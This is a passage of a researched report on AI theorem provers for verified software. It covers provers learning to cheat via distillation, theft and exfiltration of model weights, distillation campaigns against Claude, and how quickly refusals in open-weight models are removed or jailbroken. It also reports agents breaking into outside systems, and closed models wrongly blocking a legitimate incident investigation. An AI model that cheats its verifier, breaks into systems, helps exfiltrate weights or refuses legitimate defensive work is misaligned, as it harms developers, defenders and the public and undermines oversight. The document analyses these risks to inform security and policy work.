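For a specialised prover such as AlphaProof, the danger is small. It can't edit the statement it has to prove, and it has few ways to act on anything outside the proof. A prover built on a general language model is more worrying, because it has usually also trained on ordinary coding tasks, which have weaker verifiers. It may even learn to cheat through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) found that when only 1% of the distillation examples showed cheating, the habit could return during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of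 task. A developer can therefore end up with a prover that cheats even after giving it only sound proof tasks.

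## How could the weights be stolen or copied, and has it happened?

A developer that notices its prover cheating can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down. These measures don't affect a copy that somebody else runs or retrains, and the developer can't see the requests to it, block the dangerous ones or ban the user.

Stealing an API key, the code that lets a program use an online service, is less serious than stealing a model's weights, because the company can cancel the key but can't disable a stolen copy of the weights. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions a hacktivist who worked with stolen API keys.

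Developers protect a model partly by training it to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights themselves. They also use separate programs to screen requests and answers, have staff look for misuse, and limit who may have an account. Someone who steals the weights avoids these outside safeguards and can then try to train away the refusals.

Two of Anthropic's models show how much can depend on safeguards outside the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are reportedly one model with different safeguards. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* describes Fable as Anthropic's way of bringing some of Mythos's abilities to the public, while Mythos is open only to members of a restricted programme. If they are one model, anyone who stole the weights behind the public version would also have the restricted one.

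### How well developers protect the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, sets out the usual scale for security against weight theft. Each of its five levels corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
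| 4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies, with the theft as a top priority |

RAND's researchers list 38 ways to get at the weights, many of which don't start with a software flaw. An attacker might bribe or threaten an employee, tamper with hardware before delivery, or get into the building. The researchers thought no developer could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would require help from governments.

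Developers have mostly described their own security level indirectly. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. That would put its security near level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends level 2 for models that could seriously help cyber attackers, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These are targets, so the level Google DeepMind has actually reached may be different.

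On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the leading Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask how they protect their weights. He also requested data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at the weights. The companies did not immediately respond, according to Alexandra Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Until developers answer such questions in public or let outsiders test their defences, nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence which security level they meet.

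An untrusted prover may also be a threat from the inside. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside systems, and Alper notes that Meta and Google have seen similar behaviour. This is different from agents copying their own weights, but an agent that can break into systems and is connected to the developer's network could help a thief steal the weights, or carry out part of the theft unasked.

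### How long the weights take to leave

Large models have one natural defence, which is that their weights are big files. If a model has $N$ weights stored at $b$ bits each, and the machines that hold it can send out at most $r$ bits a second, copying it over the network takes

$$t=\frac{N\,b}{r}$$

Suppose the limit is 1 megabit a second, or $10^6$ bits. A prover with 3 billion weights, the size of AlphaProof's network, takes up $4.8\times10^{10}$ bits at 16 bits per weight, so copying it out would take 48,000 seconds, or about 13 hours. A general model with a trillion weights would take about 93 days, even at 8 bits per weight.

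| Model | Size | Time to copy at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 16 bits each | 6 GB | 13 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 93 days |
| 1 trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each | 0.5 TB | 46 days |

A thief could steal the small prover overnight, but stealing the large one would take three months, which gives a security team time to notice. Anthropic included a limit of this kind in its 2025 security measures for this reason. A thief with enough control of the machines can get around the limit by compressing the weights first, as the last row shows, though this loses some quality. A thief can also send pieces out by several routes that each have their own limit.

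A limit on network traffic also doesn't prevent physical theft. Six gigabytes fit on a memory stick, and a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers run popular models in many data centres, sometimes on other companies' machines, so each data centre needs its own limit and guards.

Even so, this defence works best for the models an attacker would most want. A system like AlphaProof is easy to steal but can only write Lean tactics. The general models inside newer provers are much more useful and probably far larger, which would make them harder to steal.

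### The record of theft

According to Alper, outsiders know of few cases in which malicious actors stole a model's weights. The best-known leaks, including that of Meta's model in 2023, came from people who already had legitimate access. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that in January 2024 an employee of one of the French company's early customers leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model. Better defences at Meta's or Mistral's own data centres would not have prevented either leak.

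The short record is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. A company that does notice may not announce it, and an intelligence agency with a stolen model would have good reason to keep quiet. Most models of the past few years were also less worth stealing than current ones. Khanna's letters warn that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger everyone, but they don't describe a theft that has happened.

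### Copying a model by asking it questions

There is far more evidence of distillation, which copies a model by training another model on its answers. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It objects when competitors distill its models without permission and use false accounts to get round its rules.

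In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and targeted software engineering, long tasks and the kind of reasoning that agents use. Each account would have averaged about 26 exchanges per day. A busy programmer might make as many, so a company that checked each account separately could easily miss the pattern.

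Anthropic's September report has higher figures. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals for four of the seven Chinese laboratories that the report accuses:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Fourteen days in July |
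| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the June figure, so the two can't be added. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly three million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is around 850 per account, which is much easier to spot.

Alibaba's operators are said to have put a fixed instruction in every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and to have used that reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its own customers' questions to Claude in secret and showed the customers Claude's answers, about 300,000 times in ten days. This would have given Moonshot realistic questions as well as good answers to them.

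Anthropic's list also includes Xiaomi, the maker of MiMo. If the accusation is correct, some of MiMo's skill may have come from Claude, and its high scores on exploit tests would be weaker evidence of what Xiaomi's own training achieved. This doubt applies less to Xiaomi's before-and-after experiment on the small Qwen model.

### How good the evidence is

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Its June letter asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible and make it harder for them to get advanced chips. But OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been victims. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo covered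 by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The most detailed official account of copying is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from three American security agencies. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say Moonshot used American models to improve its own at mathematics and software engineering, the two skills a model needs to prove software correct.

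At least one detail in the advisory conflicts with the models' release dates. The advisory says that DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have merged several campaigns into one. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were used to train which, though it doesn't discredit the whole document.

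Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that none of the six firms immediately responded to Bloomberg. The Chinese government did respond, in a Commerce Ministry statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry calls the accusations baseless, describes distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and says that American developers have openly distilled Chinese models. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that the claim about Alibaba was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic later put SenseTime on its own list.

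The complaint about double standards is partly fair. Engadget points out that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models. But the complaint mainly concerns whether the practice is wrong. It doesn't explain the thousands of false accounts, which an ordinary customer wouldn't need.

Large-scale copying very probably happened, but we don't know how much it has helped Chinese models, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. In November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be true, but Chinese companies also publish original training methods, including the group-relative formula that many developers of provers now use.

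### Why proofs are easy to copy well

A company that copies a model's essays or legal advice can't easily tell which answers are good, so the original developer can spoil the answers it sends to suspected copiers, as the American agencies recommend. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some ways to do this, such as limiting the depth of the reasoning, making the style inconsistent or quietly switching the suspect to a weaker model. The agencies also warn that copiers already run quality checks to detect such tricks.

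Lean is public, so a copier can check proofs almost perfectly for free. It can choose its own theorems, ask the prover to prove them, run Lean's kernel on the answers and keep only the ones that pass. If the developer spoils 90% of the proofs it sends, the copier still gets 100,000 correct proofs from a million answers. It needs ten times as many answers for each correct proof, but the proofs it keeps are no worse. The developer could instead send proofs that are correct but needlessly long and obscure, which would probably be less useful for training. The copier could respond by asking several times and keeping the shortest.

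Copied proofs can also get a weak model to the point where it succeeds often enough to learn by reinforcement. A model that proves a kind of theorem once in 1,000 tries, with 16 attempts at each, will succeed at least once on only 1.6% of them. If imitation raises its success rate to 5%, the figure becomes

$$1-0.95^{16}\approx 56\%$$

From then on, the copier can run its own training loop with Lean as the verifier and no longer needs the original model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), said of Chinese companies that "they can never get ahead of us" by distilling. This is plausible where imitation is the only way to learn, but much less so for proofs, since AlphaProof itself began by imitating human proofs and then went well beyond them through reinforcement learning.

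The same approach works less well for ordinary programs, because if the copier filters them with a weak test suite, the copy may also learn the original model's habits of cheating.

Limits on outgoing traffic don't help here, because the developer has to send out the answers it sells. If each of the 28.8 million answers cited in Anthropic's June letter was 1,000 tokens long, at about 4 bytes a token, they totaled roughly 115 GB, about a ninth the size of the trillion-weight model in the table above. Verified software adds another problem, because users need to receive the proofs to check them for themselves, and anyone who receives a proof can train on it.

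### What distillation leaves behind

Distilling a model gives the copier less than stealing its weights would. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start from and computing power for training, and the new model learns only from answers to the questions the copier thought to ask. A finished Lean proof shows the steps that worked, but it leaves out the thousands that failed and the network's estimates of how promising each position was, both of which help a prover search. Developers of general models often hide much of the reasoning behind an answer because it would help copiers, who go to great trouble to extract it. A thief with the weights gets all of this at once, along with abilities that the developer never offered to the public.

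Outside safeguards can therefore protect a particular skill from copying, although they are useless once the weights are stolen. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to extract the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable, found its defences too hard to get past, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the American agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its own Kimi K3. Both accounts can be true, because a filter that blocks requests for exploits would normally allow a request for a proof or a sorting program. If attack skill comes partly from general progress in reasoning and code, the copy could still gain some of it from individually harmless answers.

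The original's safeguards are much less likely to be copied. A copier who asks only for proofs and programs collects no examples of the model refusing requests, and the answers don't contain the filters. Anthropic warns that companies often release distilled models with weak safeguards. Several of the accused companies also publish their weights, so a skill that one company kept behind filters can end up in a model that anyone may download. Others build on these models too. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one of Moonshot's.

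## How easily could a stolen or openly released prover be turned to attack?

How easily a prover could be turned to attack depends mostly on whether it is a specialised network or a general language model. A network that only writes Lean would need so much retraining that an attacker would do better to start with a different model. A general model that also proves theorems can already write code and operate a computer, so an attacker mainly has to get past its refusals, which anyone with the weights can usually do.

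### Narrow and general provers

AlphaProof is the clearest example of a narrow prover, because its network can write only Lean tactics. It probably learned something about ordinary programs from the code in its early training data, but it cannot run a command or connect to another machine. A thief would have to train it almost from scratch to do either, and could instead download a small open model that already has these skills.

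An attacker could still use AlphaProof as it is, if another model translated programs into Lean for it. At best this would reveal a flaw, and the attacker would need other tools to exploit it. Finding the flaw could also take a lot of computing power, which the attacker wouldn't get by stealing a six-gigabyte file. AlphaProof got its best results by training further on each problem, using 500 TPU-days at a time.

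DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is less narrow because it is a language model, though one specialised in Lean. Its larger version started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model whose weights are also public. Specialised training often weakens a model's other skills, so an attacker would probably prefer V3 or one of its successors.

Most of the strongest provers of 2026 are general models. AlphaProof Nexus and AlphaProof Code, for example, rely on Gemini. Aristotle is an exception because it has a specially trained search model.

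| Prover | What the weights contain | Main obstacle to using it for attack |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | A network that outputs Lean tactics | Almost everything except reasoning in Lean |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | A language model specialised in Lean | Retraining in ordinary code and the use of tools |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Gemini, plus optional use of AlphaProof | Gemini's safeguards |

### What retraining would take

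Even a general model may need more training before it attacks well. That training requires a supply of tasks, a verifier, machines that can hold the model, computing time, and people who know how to run it.

Retraining takes much more memory than running. A model with $N$ weights compressed to 4 bits each takes up half a byte per weight. A common way of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the training program also stores gradients and running averages of earlier updates:

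$$M_{\text{run}}\approx 0.5\,N\ \text{bytes},\qquad M_{\text{retrain}}\approx 16\,N\ \text{bytes}$$

| Number of weights | Memory to run, at 4 bits | Memory to retrain fully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (AlphaProof) | 1.5 GB | 48 GB |
| 320 billion | 160 GB | about 5 TB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 16 TB |

A single data-centre chip can hold the 48 GB, while 16 TB would fill about 200 chips of 80 GB each. A group without that many chips can still change a large model's behaviour by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which needs less memory.

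A small organisation can run a strong open model. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *GLM-5.3*. That is about as much as seven top gaming graphics cards have, and most users would pay a hosting company for each request instead. Putting a stolen model on somebody else's machines would be risky, so hardware is a bigger obstacle to using stolen weights than to using open ones.

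Tasks and verifiers are easy to find for some security skills. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used public bug records and a simple text comparison. Good tasks for complete network attacks are harder to make, because somebody has to build each simulated network. The work doesn't require a large staff, since a team of seven produced the Feyospace models. However, the team trained them by imitation, which is simpler than reinforcement learning.

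Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, which is the most useful published cost. Only 4% of the tasks were about security, so they accounted for about $104,000 if every task cost the same. Someone starting with an equally good general coder might need a few hundred thousand dollars to train it on security tasks, allowing for failed runs and for tasks that take longer than average. This rough guess leaves out salaries and the cost of the starting model, which a thief or a user of open weights gets for free.

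GLM-5.3 shows how much further training can change a model. It has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the base model. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) reports that Z.ai added more environments in which the model could run code, longer exercises and better ways of checking the results. These are Z.ai's own scores:

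| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known bug | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench: complete stages of a browser exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: working exploits, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| DeepSWE: long programming tasks | 46.2% | 66.9% |

The number of working exploits more than tripled without a new base model. Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model on cyber tasks. The gain therefore doesn't show how much coding practice alone would improve a model's ability to write exploits. Z.ai has not published the cost of the training. But someone who stole a general prover would be in much the same position as Z.ai was with GLM-5.2, because they would have a capable model and could train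 it further.

### How long refusals last

A general prover may be useful in an attack without further training. Its refusals would then be the main obstacle, and anyone who holds the weights can try to remove them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says refusal training is often easy to reverse once a model has been stolen or openly released. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that people who run an open model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust they are.

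Anthropic measured how much editing GLM-5.3's weights could weaken its refusals. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the edited model's refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% on one set of harmful requests and 2% on another, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same. Several developers had published similar versions within days of the release, so a user doesn't need the skill to make one.

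Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that open models are unsafe, but its result fits what others have found. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face labeled with the usual term for versions with weakened refusals. Many are probably variants of the same few models, so the count measures how common the practice is rather than how many strong models it has affected.

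An attacker often doesn't have to change the weights. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get it to engage 64% to 92% of the time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop the model from attempting exploits or simulated attacks.

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models against simulated attempts to remove a safeguard, and the safeguard withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Other researchers later defeated it with small changes to the retraining procedure.

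Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted learning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it.

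Filtering the training data will probably be less effective for provers. A developer can leave out descriptions of dangerous viruses, but a prover has to understand overflows and broken assumptions to prove that software is safe. Removing texts about exploits might still slow an attacker down, because writing exploits depends on many specific techniques that proofs don't need. But an attacker could retrain the prover on those texts, or use a crash detector to reward the skill without any texts.

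In a post for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei mentions the company's research with AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open models safer. No developer seems to have released a strong general model whose safeguards withstand determined retraining.

### What theft adds when strong models are public

An attacker who can't steal the best closed model can download the best open one. Stealing the closed model therefore gains the attacker only the difference in capability between the two, which researchers usually measure by how many months open models lag behind.

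Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a July estimate that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber attack by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also says the true lag may be slightly shorter, because its researchers made no special effort to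 get the best out of the open models.

The estimate applies only to cyber attack, and AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn." The estimate also doesn't predict how quickly open models will match the sudden jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In July, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker runs code of their choice, while the leading closed models reached it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. In August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the open model GLM-5.3 came close to it on the same benchmark. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

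| Estimate in 2026 | What it covers | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Cyber attack, mainly GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, September | Cyber attack, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber attack, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

CAISI's figure comes from Kumari's report, and the October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Both concern GLM-5.3, but they differ, probably because the two organisations combine different benchmarks. The lag on cyber attack seems to be about half a year or a little less.

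The lag is shorter in practice for many attackers. UK AISI and CAISI test American models with their external safeguards turned off, and Kumari notes that CAISI's comparison included models available only to vetted users. An ordinary criminal can't get unrestricted access to those models, so the best open model may be the strongest attack tool they can use freely, even if it is months behind the best closed one.

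There doesn't seem to be a comparable estimate for provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came out nine months after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad result, and it still solved far fewer Putnam problems than AlphaProof in the comparison by Hubert and colleagues. This suggests that open provers were more than nine months behind at the time, but it is a single comparison between two specialised systems. The best provers are now mostly general models, so the lag may be closer to Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

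The advantage from a theft also shrinks with time. If open models lag by $L$ months, the thief takes a model $a$ months after its release and needs $r$ months to put it to use, the advantage lasts about

$$L-a-r$$

months. With a lag of seven months, a model stolen two months after release and put to use a month later gives its thief four months. If the thief takes the model three months before release, $a$ is $-3$ and the advantage lasts nine months. Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to steal, and the published lags understate what a thief could gain from them, because AISI and Epoch AI count from release dates.

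Getting the best models a few months early could matter a great deal to an intelligence agency. Defenders with early access to the best closed models can find and fix the flaws those models reveal, so an attacker who waits for an open equivalent will face better-protected targets. But most criminals attack systems whose owners are slow to install patches, so an open model may be enough for them.

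### The argument over open release

In July 2026, reports that some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models set off a public dispute about releasing weights. More than 70 companies signed a letter urging the government not to ban open-weight models (PPC Land counts 77 signatories). They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

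The signatories accept that open models have "real and distinct risks," but argue that they also make advanced AI more widely available and let more people find and repair vulnerabilities. They believe defenders need models comparable to their attackers' models.

Safeguards on closed models can get in a defender's way when help is most urgent. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it tried to use leading closed models to work out what the agents had done. The models' safeguards wrongly flagged this as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open models, including GLM-5.2. Developers could partly fix this by approving trusted defenders in advance, but a small organisation may not think to apply until after a break-in.

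In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast.

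Recent evidence from Epoch AI supports Papadatos on this point. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in Firefox, the repaired source code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Users were still exposed to flaws that defenders had already fixed. Faster updates would help, whether or not developers publish their models' weights.

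Amodei did not sign the letter, but he says that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open-weight models. He considers harmless ones a public good, but he objects to dangerous ones because developers can't easily monitor their use and can never withdraw them. He points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop criminals. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

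He also doubts that wide access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where someone might make a virus quickly but a vaccine campaign takes years. Defenders are better placed in software, because they can fix a flaw once and send the fix to everyone. The delay in updating Firefox is therefore more relevant to provers than his biology example.

Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones. They disagree less than the public dispute suggested, since neither wants a general ban and both acknowledge real risks. They differ mainly on what to assume about a dangerous model before anyone has tested it.

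As a compromise, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That gave some defenders a head start, but many organisations take much longer than two weeks to install updates. Anthropic's later tests show that the model's refusals could offer little protection once the weights were public.

The case for open release is strongest for narrow provers. Publishing a network like AlphaProof's would help people check proofs of their software and give attackers little they could use directly. But general models now do as well or better on many hard proofs, so defenders will often want those instead. The weights of these general models also contain the skills an attacker needs.

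Some supporters of verified software have hoped for this kind of release. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro describe a scenario in which researchers adapt Llama 4, an open general model from Meta, to write verified software and hardware. The adapted model "spreads widely", organisations use it to replace their old code, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Goldhaber and Omohundro expect access to powerful models to grow in any case, and acknowledge that this will make both attack and defence easier.

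In their scenario, attackers would have the same model from the first day. They could use it to search any program that its owner had not yet replaced, and would need to find only one flaw. Owners would have to write specifications, check them and install the new code, which is slow work even with a very good prover. The release would probably make people safer in the long run if most owners finished that work, but old and neglected systems could be in more danger than before.

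## Do programmes for verified software speed up dangerous capabilities?

Programmes for verified software probably speed up dangerous capabilities a little, mainly by publishing training tasks and checking tools. These can help other laboratories build provers even if the programmes never release one.

### Four channels

The most obvious way a programme could speed up dangerous capabilities is by training a prover that somebody then steals or copies. Good security reduces this risk, and a programme that trains no model avoids it.

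Programmes also publish tasks and checkers, which other laboratories can use to train their own provers. Good tasks are expensive to produce, so publishing them saves other developers money, and the publisher can't choose which developers benefit.

Such material can be used for purposes far from its original one. Google runs OSS-Fuzz to help open-source projects fix their bugs, but Xiaomi used OSS-Fuzz records to train MiMo to trigger those bugs.

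Published methods are even easier to reuse, as the spread of DeepSeek's group-relative formula shows. The last channel is people and money. A programme trains researchers who may later work elsewhere, and its successes may persuade investors to fund more of the same work.

For any channel, the speed-up depends on what would have happened without the programme. If a capability arrives at time $t_1$ with the programme and would have arrived at $t_0$ without it, the speed-up is

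$$t_0-t_1$$

This can be close to zero even for an impressive result, if another laboratory was about to achieve it.

### ARIA's plan for a closed laboratory

The British research agency ARIA has had to think about this question more concretely than most funders. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has run since mid-2024. In the original design, human experts with AI assistants would write a mathematical model of something like a power grid and specify what counts as safe operation. A very capable AI system in a secure facility would then write software to control the grid and a proof that the software met the specification. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, people would rely on the checked proof without having to trust the system that wrote it.

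ARIA set aside £18 million for one organisation to build the machine-learning part, mostly by further training an existing frontier model. An early notice, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, called for measures against leaks of the weights and of "most concrete algorithmic ideas". ARIA preferred trade secrets to patents and expected that much of the research would not be public by default.

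The first formal call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), warned of "substantial misuse risks" if the work succeeded. It gave no examples, but a system that can write control software for any specification can also write it for a harmful one, such as causing a blackout. The proof would show only that the software meets the specification.

ARIA therefore attached unusual conditions to the money:

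- The organisation had to be a non-profit based in the UK. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, though they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board.
- The board's sole mission had to be making sure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity.
- The organisation needed a process for reviewing every release, including publications, commercial licences, online access and weights.
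- Its security had to be good enough to stop the technology from spreading "unintentionally and irreversibly".

The full call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), followed in June. It justified the conditions by the "potential externalities" of poor risk management or security, meaning harm to people outside the project. It pointed applicants to RAND's report on protecting model weights and required them to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. It allowed them up to 10 pages for their technical plans and up to 40 for how they would organise, govern and secure the work.

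Both calls also asked applicants to measure what existing tools could do and predict how the scores would rise over two years, from general progress in AI as well as their own contribution. A funder needs such an estimate to work out how much a project will speed up progress. A few months later, ARIA abandoned the plan because of its own estimate.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA cancelled the £18 million award in November 2025, before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David "davidad" Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the organisation was meant to develop would "come online soon by default". He also thought ARIA would more likely than not have rejected all the applicants.

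Dalrymple argued that a specialist team would add much less than he had thought, not that these abilities had turned out to be harmless.

The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing specifications, building proofs and checking them. ARIA later also dropped its planned second round of work on physical systems and shifted its applications funding towards cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that it had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chatbot, but progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available."

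Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. Its toolkit should let large numbers of AI agents work on proofs in parallel, with a checker that runs close to the model, perhaps on the same machines. It should also record abandoned attempts as well as successful ones.

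These features would suit a laboratory that wants to train a prover, because a prover needs a fast checker and could learn from failed attempts as well as finished proofs. Outsiders would see the failed attempts only if the toolkit's users published them.

Dalrymple regards this use of the toolkit as a benefit. He said frontier companies are "eager for new, challenging tasks" and could use the toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning, which would make the toolkit more useful. He also pointed out that a proof kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. A model can still exploit a weak specification, as Tan's did, so the quality of the published specifications will affect what models learn from them.

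The programme's current focus is a £20 million call for verified security software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers three to six "blue teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important components, such as the software that controls access to a private network, and prove their key security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and in the seventh week a separate "red team" tries to break what they have built.

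Blue teams keep ownership of their programs and tools but must publish all their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can check the security claims. The red team does not have to publish its working attacks, which would be more directly useful to an attacker. If each team finishes one component per cycle until November 2027, the call will produce roughly 20 to 40 components with public proofs.

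It is too early to judge the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a second application round that closed on 31 October, with decisions due a month later. In mid-November the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still said the first-round winners would be named "in the coming months".

| Channel | ARIA's plan in mid-2025 | ARIA's plan since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One organisation builds it in a secure facility | No organisation with this task |
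| Tasks and checkers | Open-source toolkit | Larger open-source toolkit, plus public specifications and proofs |
| Methods | Machine-learning methods secret by default | Toolkit open by default |
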